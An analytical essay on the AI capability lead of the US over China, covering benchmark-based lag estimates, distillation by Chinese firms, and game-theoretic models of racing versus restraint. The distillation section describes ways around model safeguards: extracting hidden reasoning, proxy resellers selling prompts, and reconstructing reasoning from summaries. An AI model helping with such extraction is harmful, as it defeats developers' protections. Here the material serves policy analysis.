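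### How 5 percent and eight months can describe the same pair

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released V3.2. GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6, so the American model leads by 7.4 points.

Epoch AI converts such a gap into months by finding the last day on which the leading US model scored no higher than the Chinese one, counting scores within one point as equal. For DeepSeek-V3.2 that day was 15 April 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 144.0. The next day OpenAI released o3, which scores 146.8. GPT-5.2 came out almost eight months later, so both descriptions of the gap are correct.

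The percentage gap between scores is less informative than the lag in months because Epoch's index has no natural zero. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the ranking and the lag in months would stay the same, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would grow from 5 to 14 percent.

Arena's scores have the same problem, and they are the basis of the most quoted percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6, which had 1,503 points in March 2026, with ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, which had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 percent of the Chinese score. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. By the usual chess formula, the American model's expected share of the votes is:

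1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Users comparing the two models' answers would therefore prefer Claude's about 56 percent of the time. That advantage is small, but it does not show how long ByteDance would need to catch up.

Bloomberg Intelligence took its 3 percent gap from LiveBench, a test of questions, puzzles and tasks on which Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, so the percentage has a clearer meaning here. Still, DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was 14 percent larger. Near the top of a test, models with similar scores can differ greatly in how often they fail.

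The same gap in points also represents fewer months when the frontier rises faster. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points and four months. In December 2025, a similar gap in points had represented almost eight months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open and closed models resembles the one between the countries.

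A lag measured on a single day can also mislead, because scores jump when companies release new models, so an average over many days is safer. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, scores 149.9. The frontier had reached that level with GPT-5 on 7 August and stayed close to it until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Opus 4.5 was one week behind by Epoch's rule, but three and a half months behind counting from the release of GPT-5.

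All these lags are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes them from forward-looking gaps, which measure how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A forward-looking gap is a forecast and depends on assumptions about future compute, talent and help from AI. People often confuse the two, for example by assuming that a six-month lag means China will match today's best American model in six months.

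### Estimates for the United States and China

Government institutes have also estimated the gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026, according to Inc. Russia. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV.

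| Estimate | Date of the data | Comparison | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best model from each country on a combined index, day by day | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Top model from each country in Arena's user votes | 2.7% |
| NIST | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against US frontier models | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | Chinese open-weight models against earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
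| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Top model from each country on LiveBench | 3% |

The percentages suggest that China is closing the gap quickly. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The estimates in months have changed less. The UK institute's range was six to ten months for most of 2025, which suggests that China gained some ground. But in November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, close to the average since 2023, and reported that the gap could grow to nine months.

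Bloomberg's series also depends on one model from each country. Robert Lea, the analyst behind it, cautioned that such rankings shift, and only three of LiveBench's top fifteen models were Chinese.

Stanford HAI and Epoch disagree about whether China has ever led. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas on Epoch's index every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. They differ partly because Stanford HAI uses rankings from Arena, where users vote for the answers they like, while Epoch combines scores on many tests. In Stanford's own figures for February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1, which is better evidence of near parity than of a Chinese lead.

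For public models in late 2026, a lead of six to seven months is the best-supported estimate.

### Distillation and other ways to follow

Some of China's progress comes from distilling the models of companies that are ahead. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes this authorized use from adversarial distillation, in which a company copies a rival's model without permission.

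Distillation saves a follower from repeating expensive work. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can skip that trial and error by training directly on the leader's successful answers. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

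In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Senate testimony by the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026). One of the companies, MiniMax, accounted for roughly 13 million exchanges and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little help. By September Anthropic had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies. According to a CNAS paper (2026), skills copied by one Chinese developer can spread to others.

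Message counts do not measure how much the companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls most distillation rather benign, since developers often use a model just to clean up data they already have. It describes the impact of the campaigns Anthropic reported in February as very mixed, though nobody outside the companies knows how much use went undetected. Another newsletter, Interconnected, argued that independent start-ups distil because they lack data, while large technology groups need distillation less because they can draw on their other businesses. Anthropic had not accused any of the large groups at that point, but its September report named Alibaba, which weakens the argument.

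ChinaTalk prefers to call fast following as a whole "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data or practice tasks for reinforcement learning for much less.

Epoch AI doubts that picking up a leader's ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Most followers don't understand the method that quickly. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy what works.

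American companies have started to defend their models against distillation. According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about it through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent and may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

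These results may not last, as Anthropic acknowledges. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code the model writes and the commands it runs. A follower can copy these and test which ones work.

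### From 16 times the compute to a 13-month lead

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much of its lag China has made up through distillation. ChinaTalk sets out the calculation:

1. The top US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
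3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead of 6.5.

Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so it takes four halvings to bring the ratio down to equality. If each halving has the same effect, it costs the leader 13/4 = 3.25 months, or about 3.3. For a compute ratio *R*, the rule is:

lead from compute alone = 3.25 × log₂(*R*) months

By this rule, distillation is worth as much to China as two halvings, or four times its present compute. The table extends the calculation to smaller ratios, assuming either that distillation always recovers half of the lead or that it always recovers 6.5 months.

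| Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone | Distillation recovers half | Distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 to 1 | 9.75 | 4.9 | 3.25 |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 3.25 | 1.6 | −3.25 |

The last figure would put China ahead with half the compute, which distillation alone could hardly achieve, because a company cannot learn from a rival's models once its own are better. Distillation must therefore recover less as the gap closes, so it is safer to assume that it recovers half.

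The rule also assumes a particular speed of progress. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, the leaders' effective compute, which includes better methods as well as more chips, must be doubling every 3.25 months, or growing about 13-fold a year. If it doubled every two months instead, the same ratio would be worth only eight months.

The estimated lead depends just as much on which ratio is used. Segal's national totals, 75 percent and 15 percent, give a ratio of 5 to 1 and a lead of 7.5 months. Someone who used that ratio would conclude that compute explains almost all of the observed lag and that distillation adds very little. IFP's ratio is better suited to the question because it compares the companies that train frontier models. But American companies also use a lot of compute to serve their customers, so their advantage in research may be smaller than 16 to 1.

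IFP also has to assume that both sides use their compute equally well. Chinese companies might get more out of each chip, since scarcity gives them a reason to. ChinaTalk finds this argument unconvincing, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and both sides learn from each other's discoveries.

The distillation estimate is the weakest part because IFP had little evidence to calibrate it beyond DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The remaining 6.5 months also match the lag Epoch observes, though the match would be stronger evidence if IFP had made its estimate without knowing that lag.

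### Errors that shrink or stretch the lead

Public rankings leave out models that companies have not released. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, based on its writer's personal estimate, which would make the lead about nine months.

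Benchmark saturation also hides a lead, because the best models all score too close to the maximum to be ranked reliably. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the best score rose from about 60 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If two companies' models both score 99 percent, one company may still be a year ahead on harder work. Many benchmarks also contain invalid questions. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 42 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a mathematics test, to be invalid.

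SPAR found that companies' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, more than twice the 2.3-point gap on LiveBench. The bias was about the same for American and Chinese companies, so it largely cancels out when both scores come from the developers. But an analyst who compares one company's own score with an independent score for its rival can easily rank them in the wrong order.

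Test scores can overstate a follower's abilities if its model was trained on the leader's outputs. A model trained on Claude's answers to coding problems, for example, may do well on coding tests but handle unfamiliar work less well. A Chinese model's score also combines what China can do alone with what it gets from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate homegrown capabilities from those that depend on American models, smuggled chips and stolen secrets. This distinction matters most for predicting how a deliberate American slowdown would affect the lead.

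Many of the estimates come from people who want a particular policy. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), groups a set of recommendations under the heading of extending the American lead. Anthropic wants democracies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months, and argues that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in the chip controls could lock it in. IFP's rule supports the 12-month figure. At the pace of progress IFP assumes, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's compute, even without distillation.

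Other people have reasons to make the lead sound small. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", which is an argument against slowing down. His figure is close to Epoch's, so it is reasonable even though he used it to support a policy.

### Turnover among companies

The lead among American companies is much shorter and changes hands often. Epoch's scores and release dates give the following order for 2025.

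| Company | Model | Took first place | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 22 days |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April | 84 days |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July | 29 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August | 103 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | Still first in mid-December |

First place changed hands four times in about seven months, and no company held it for four consecutive months. But Grok 4 outscored o3 by only 0.7 points, well within Epoch's margin of uncertainty. If the one-point rule applies here too, Grok 4 tied with o3, OpenAI led alone or jointly for 216 days, and first place changed hands only twice.

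On 11 December, GPT-5.2 was two points and just over three weeks behind Gemini 3 Pro, while the best Chinese model was almost eight months behind. Arena's scores also show a small gap between the leading companies. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, enough to win about 76 percent of votes between them. But by March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so the first would win about 53 percent of votes against the fourth.

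IFP's rule works poorly for Google and OpenAI. If Google had one and a half to three times OpenAI's compute, as the AI Futures Project estimated, the rule would put Google two to five months ahead, yet OpenAI led for most of April to November 2025. Google uses its chips for many things besides training its best model. A few months is also about the time between major releases, so which company leads on a given day can depend on their release schedules.

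## Modelling the choice between speed and caution

A lead of six or seven months gives the leader room to slow down, but it may choose not to. Each side's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. The modeller lists each player's options, gives each player a payoff for every combination of choices, and looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. Much of the argument about AI races is over whether mutual restraint can also be an equilibrium.

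### Three games and the forecasts they support

In the simplest version, each of two rivals either races or holds back. The table gives invented payoffs for one rival, and the other faces the same ones.

| Outcome for one rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Restraint fails in a prisoner's dilemma because each rival does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing yields 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

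In a trust dilemma, each rival prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome but fears holding back while the other races, so it does what it expects the other to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so the payoffs alone do not determine the forecast. With these numbers, a rival should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

In a preemption game, each player chooses when to act. Suppose two companies are developing the same dangerous system, which becomes safer with each year of testing. The first to release it earns 100 if it works safely, and the other earns nothing. If they release it in the same year, they split the 100.

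| Year in which both plan to release | Chance that the system is safe | Expected payoff for each | Payoff for releasing alone, a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 45 | 80 |
| 3 | 80% | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 60% | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 40% | 20 | – |

Either company can raise its payoff from 45 to 80 by moving from year four to year three. Once both have moved, each has the same incentive to move to year two and then to year one, when the system will probably fail. The danger comes from how close the race is, since a company that knew its rival could not be ready before year four could safely wait until year three.

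*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this logic to an extreme case, in which the winner takes everything and every player faces the same catastrophic risk whether it waits or deploys. The loss from a catastrophe therefore cancels out of the decision, and the players race however large that loss is. But the loss does affect the decision if waiting makes a catastrophe less likely. In the example above, if each company lost more than 350 from a failure, neither would gain by leaving year four early.

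A forecaster who hears that Washington and Beijing will inspect each other's data centres should react differently depending on which game best describes their rivalry. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection alone changes little, because each side would race even if it were sure that the other had stopped. It helps only if cheating brings a penalty. In a trust dilemma, each side may need only the assurance that the other has stopped, so inspection could make a slowdown much more likely. In a preemption game, the forecaster should mainly watch the gap between the rivals, since a narrowing gap brings release dates forward.

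### How much safety each team gives up

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the model that much later work extends. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

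A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

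*s* = μ / (*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More rivals or more enmity raises the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because a team gains less by skimping on precautions when skill matters more.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the two best teams divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40 percent risk of disaster, while one that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70 percent risk. The model thus supports the common claim that a comfortable lead makes the leader more careful.

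The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk rises with knowledge in these examples because knowledge adds more risk in close contests than it removes in lopsided ones. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent when knowledge is private and 42 percent when it is public.

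Extra rivals can also make a race safer when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, every firm gets zero in a disaster, so the disaster hurts them all equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that a setback hurts only the participant that ignored safety. That assumption suits a forecast about lawsuits or a failed product, while Armstrong and colleagues' assumption suits one about loss of control. But zero is also the lowest payoff in their model, so it cannot represent a disaster that is worse than the victory of a hated rival, as human extinction might be.

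### RAND's condition for restraint

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced the race to two identical countries that choose once, at the same time, between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Both countries pay a cost *c*, which stands for catastrophic risk, if either accelerates. Country 1's expected payoffs are:

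| Country 1 | Country 2 chooses baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Accelerating alone beats mutual caution if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. If it exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

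With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.2, the left side is 18. If *c* is 10, a country gets 70 from mutual caution and 78 from accelerating alone, so both accelerate and each gets 60. If *c* is 30, accelerating alone brings only 58, so mutual caution becomes stable. Even then, a country would choose caution only if it were more than 60 percent confident that the other would too.

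Racing remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes. Once one country races, both bear *c* in full, so the other cannot protect itself by being careful and may as well improve its chance of being first. This result follows from the assumption that one reckless country creates as much risk as two. If a second racer made disaster more likely, a large enough *c* could make caution the best response even to a rival that was racing. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that future work could change.

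They also assume that both countries see the same costs and benefits. Suppose instead that the United States puts *c* at 30 and China puts it at 10, with the other numbers unchanged. China then accelerates whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer mutual caution, but it expects China to accelerate and does so too, so one government's low estimate of the danger is enough to produce a race.

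In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn interim returns from weaker AI along the way. Both might start with caution and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. If interim returns are the same at either speed, the threat works as long as

*c* > *q*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

where *q* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With *c* = 10 and the other numbers as before, two countries that would race in the one-shot game can sustain caution if *q* is below about 56 percent. Cheating brings a head start only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, and otherwise it starts a race that both would rather have avoided. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and react. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, and easier if countries detect cheating sooner.

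Interim returns can weaken this result, because a company or country that moves faster may sell more AI in the meantime, increasing the reward for cheating. But cooperation becomes easier if both sides earn more under mutual caution than in a race, and Abraham and colleagues show that this effect outweighs the first when AGI is far enough away.

RAND's other work on the subject is more pessimistic about the short run. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable. Root finds conditions that could favour cooperation only after including existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

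### The argument that it is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that people who favour racing have misidentified the game. They accept two premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put their own survival first. They then argue that a country would face three dangers if both premises were true:

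- A rival with nuclear weapons would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before it was finished.
- A technology able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own developer if people lost control of it.
- The few people in charge of the system would gain the same overwhelming power at home, which in the United States could end liberal democracy.

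On this view, a country would prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. A country with these payoffs should hold back if it believes there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will too, so they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. They also expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that are hard to hide, though they concede that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would change this.

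A trust dilemma can still end in a race. In one example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, so they go ahead. They would hold back if inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent.

Someone who models the race as a prisoner's dilemma would dispute the value assigned to racing alone. A country whose rival had really stopped could test its system thoroughly and still win, so it would be much less likely to lose control of the system than in a close race. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the rival would not stay idle once it discovered the project, and that a threat of attack would remain.

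Their third danger is a less persuasive reason to expect governments to be cautious. A president or party leader who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power at home, and China's leaders have no liberal democracy to protect. The first two dangers, war and loss of control, threaten the leaders themselves, so the case for a trust dilemma is strongest if leaders take those dangers seriously and weaker if they expect to manage both.

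### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Abraham and colleagues' formula does not specify how bad a catastrophe must be relative to the prize. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May. Two of the seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

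Two countries each choose to race or pause. The country with the greater capability is Δ ahead, and σ stands for technological uncertainty. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

A country that races accepts a safety level *s* below 1 and gains speed in return. Its chance of beating a rival that pauses rises from *P* to

*P* / [*P* + (1 − *P*) exp(−(1 − *s*)/σ)]

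A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both countries *C*. A country's expected payoff is then:

(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

where *s* is its own safety level and *s′* is its rival's. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk. Comparing the payoffs from racing and pausing gives two thresholds for *C*. With *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ, a country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

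*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

and it prefers to pause even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*b*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Take equal rivals (*P* = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1), with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing (*s* = 0.85) and σ = 0.1. Then *b* is 1.5, and racing against a rival that pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The thresholds are:

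(1/0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

(0.85/0.15) × 3.482 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9

Racing is therefore the only equilibrium if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and above 8.9 only mutual pausing is stable. The payoffs at four values of *C* show how the game changes from one type to another.

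| *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Racing |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Racing or pausing |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Racing or pausing |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the next two are trust dilemmas, which require very different levels of trust. At *C* = 2, a country should pause only if it is about 79 percent sure that its rival will, but at *C* = 5, about 20 percent is enough.

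If σ rises to 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then raises the chance of winning to only 68 percent. One country always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formula, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when *W* = 0.7 and σ is back at 0.1.

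The results depend heavily on the assumption that a pause removes all risk. Even if both countries pause, one of them still wins, so "pausing" here means building superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety. A real ban, under which nobody built it, would need a separate payoff. If the careful route instead carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and racing gave the same speed advantage as before, the thresholds for equal rivals would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 2.7 and 13.8. A government therefore has less reason to pause if it doubts that its safety researchers can remove the risk.

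The 15 percent figure is uncertain too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of very bad outcomes. Respondents were estimating the overall danger from advanced AI, not how much of it comes from racing.

Unequal rivals can produce another outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, which with σ = 0.1 gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because its position is already strong, but the follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Below that range both countries race, and above it both pause. In this model, a long lead makes the leader more cautious, as in Armstrong and colleagues' work, but it may also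 make the follower desperate enough to race. A forecast that the leader will pause therefore doesn't imply that both countries will slow down.

Roussel and colleagues argue that *C*, as governments perceive it, is rising. They cite open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence predates the Trump administration's 2025 plan to win the AI race, and signing a declaration requires little of a government. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates.

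A forecaster can turn the thresholds into a rough forecast. Suppose they give a 50 percent chance that both governments put *C* below 1.6, a 45 percent chance that both put it between 1.6 and 8.9, and a 5 percent chance that both put it higher. If they also expect a pause one time in five in the middle range, the overall chance of a pause is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.14. Of that total, 0.09 depends on the one-in-five estimate, a judgment about trust that cannot be derived from the model.

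### Racing above a moving safety threshold

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause immediately makes the world safe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) drops that assumption and lets two firms adjust their speed continuously.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold, and the rate at which it strikes, called the hazard, may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

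A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. If two firms advance together, each firm's profit therefore grows by α − β per unit of progress. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

Suppose both firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and discount future profits at rate *r*. If they pace together forever, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) a year without risk, and each firm's future is worth

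1 / [*r* − *g*(α − β)]

times its current annual profit. If they race together forever under a constant hazard λ, their profits grow faster but may end at any time, so the value is

1 / [*r* − (α − β) + λ]

Joint pacing pays more when its denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right side is the growth that firms give up by pacing. With *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, it is 0.1 a year. A hazard of that size means roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. At a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 5 times current profit, while racing is worth 6.7 times at a hazard of 0.05, 5 times at 0.1 and 3.3 times at 0.2. When the hazard grows during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

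This comparison shows which joint outcome the firms would prefer. Separately checking whether either firm would depart from that outcome on its own gives two equilibrium cutoffs. To illustrate them, let α be 0.3 and β be 0.1.

| Effective hazard per year | Which outcome pays both firms more | Which strategies are in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing | Racing only |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Pacing | Racing and pacing |
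| Above 0.15 | Pacing | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff is the same number as in the payoff comparison. A firm that races from a tie sets the frontier, so it can guarantee at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does. Pacing therefore cannot last if a joint race is worth more. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but a firm that slows down alone loses ground while the danger from its rival's racing remains. Above the upper cutoff, a firm with a small lead would gain by pacing for a while even against a rival that always races.

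The upper cutoff depends on α but not on β. If α were 0.6 and β 0.4, pacing would still give the higher payoff above a hazard of 0.1 a year, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to 0.3. Firms whose profits depend mainly on being ahead of each other can therefore keep racing at three times the hazard at which both would prefer to stop. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. With *g* = 0.8, pacing gives the higher payoff once the hazard exceeds 0.04.

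An agreement to pace may also come too late. Capabilities already above the threshold keep producing risk during a pause. If the frontier is one unit ahead and *g* is 0.5, a complete halt takes two years to become safe. When safety is too far behind, the leader does better to keep racing than to pause, lose growth and still face the remaining risk.

Companies can also hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.3, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 1.1 years at a constant hazard of 0.11, 2.4 years at 0.12 and 7.5 years at 0.14. With these invented numbers, hiding a model for a few months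 would break an agreement only if the hazard were barely high enough to justify one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

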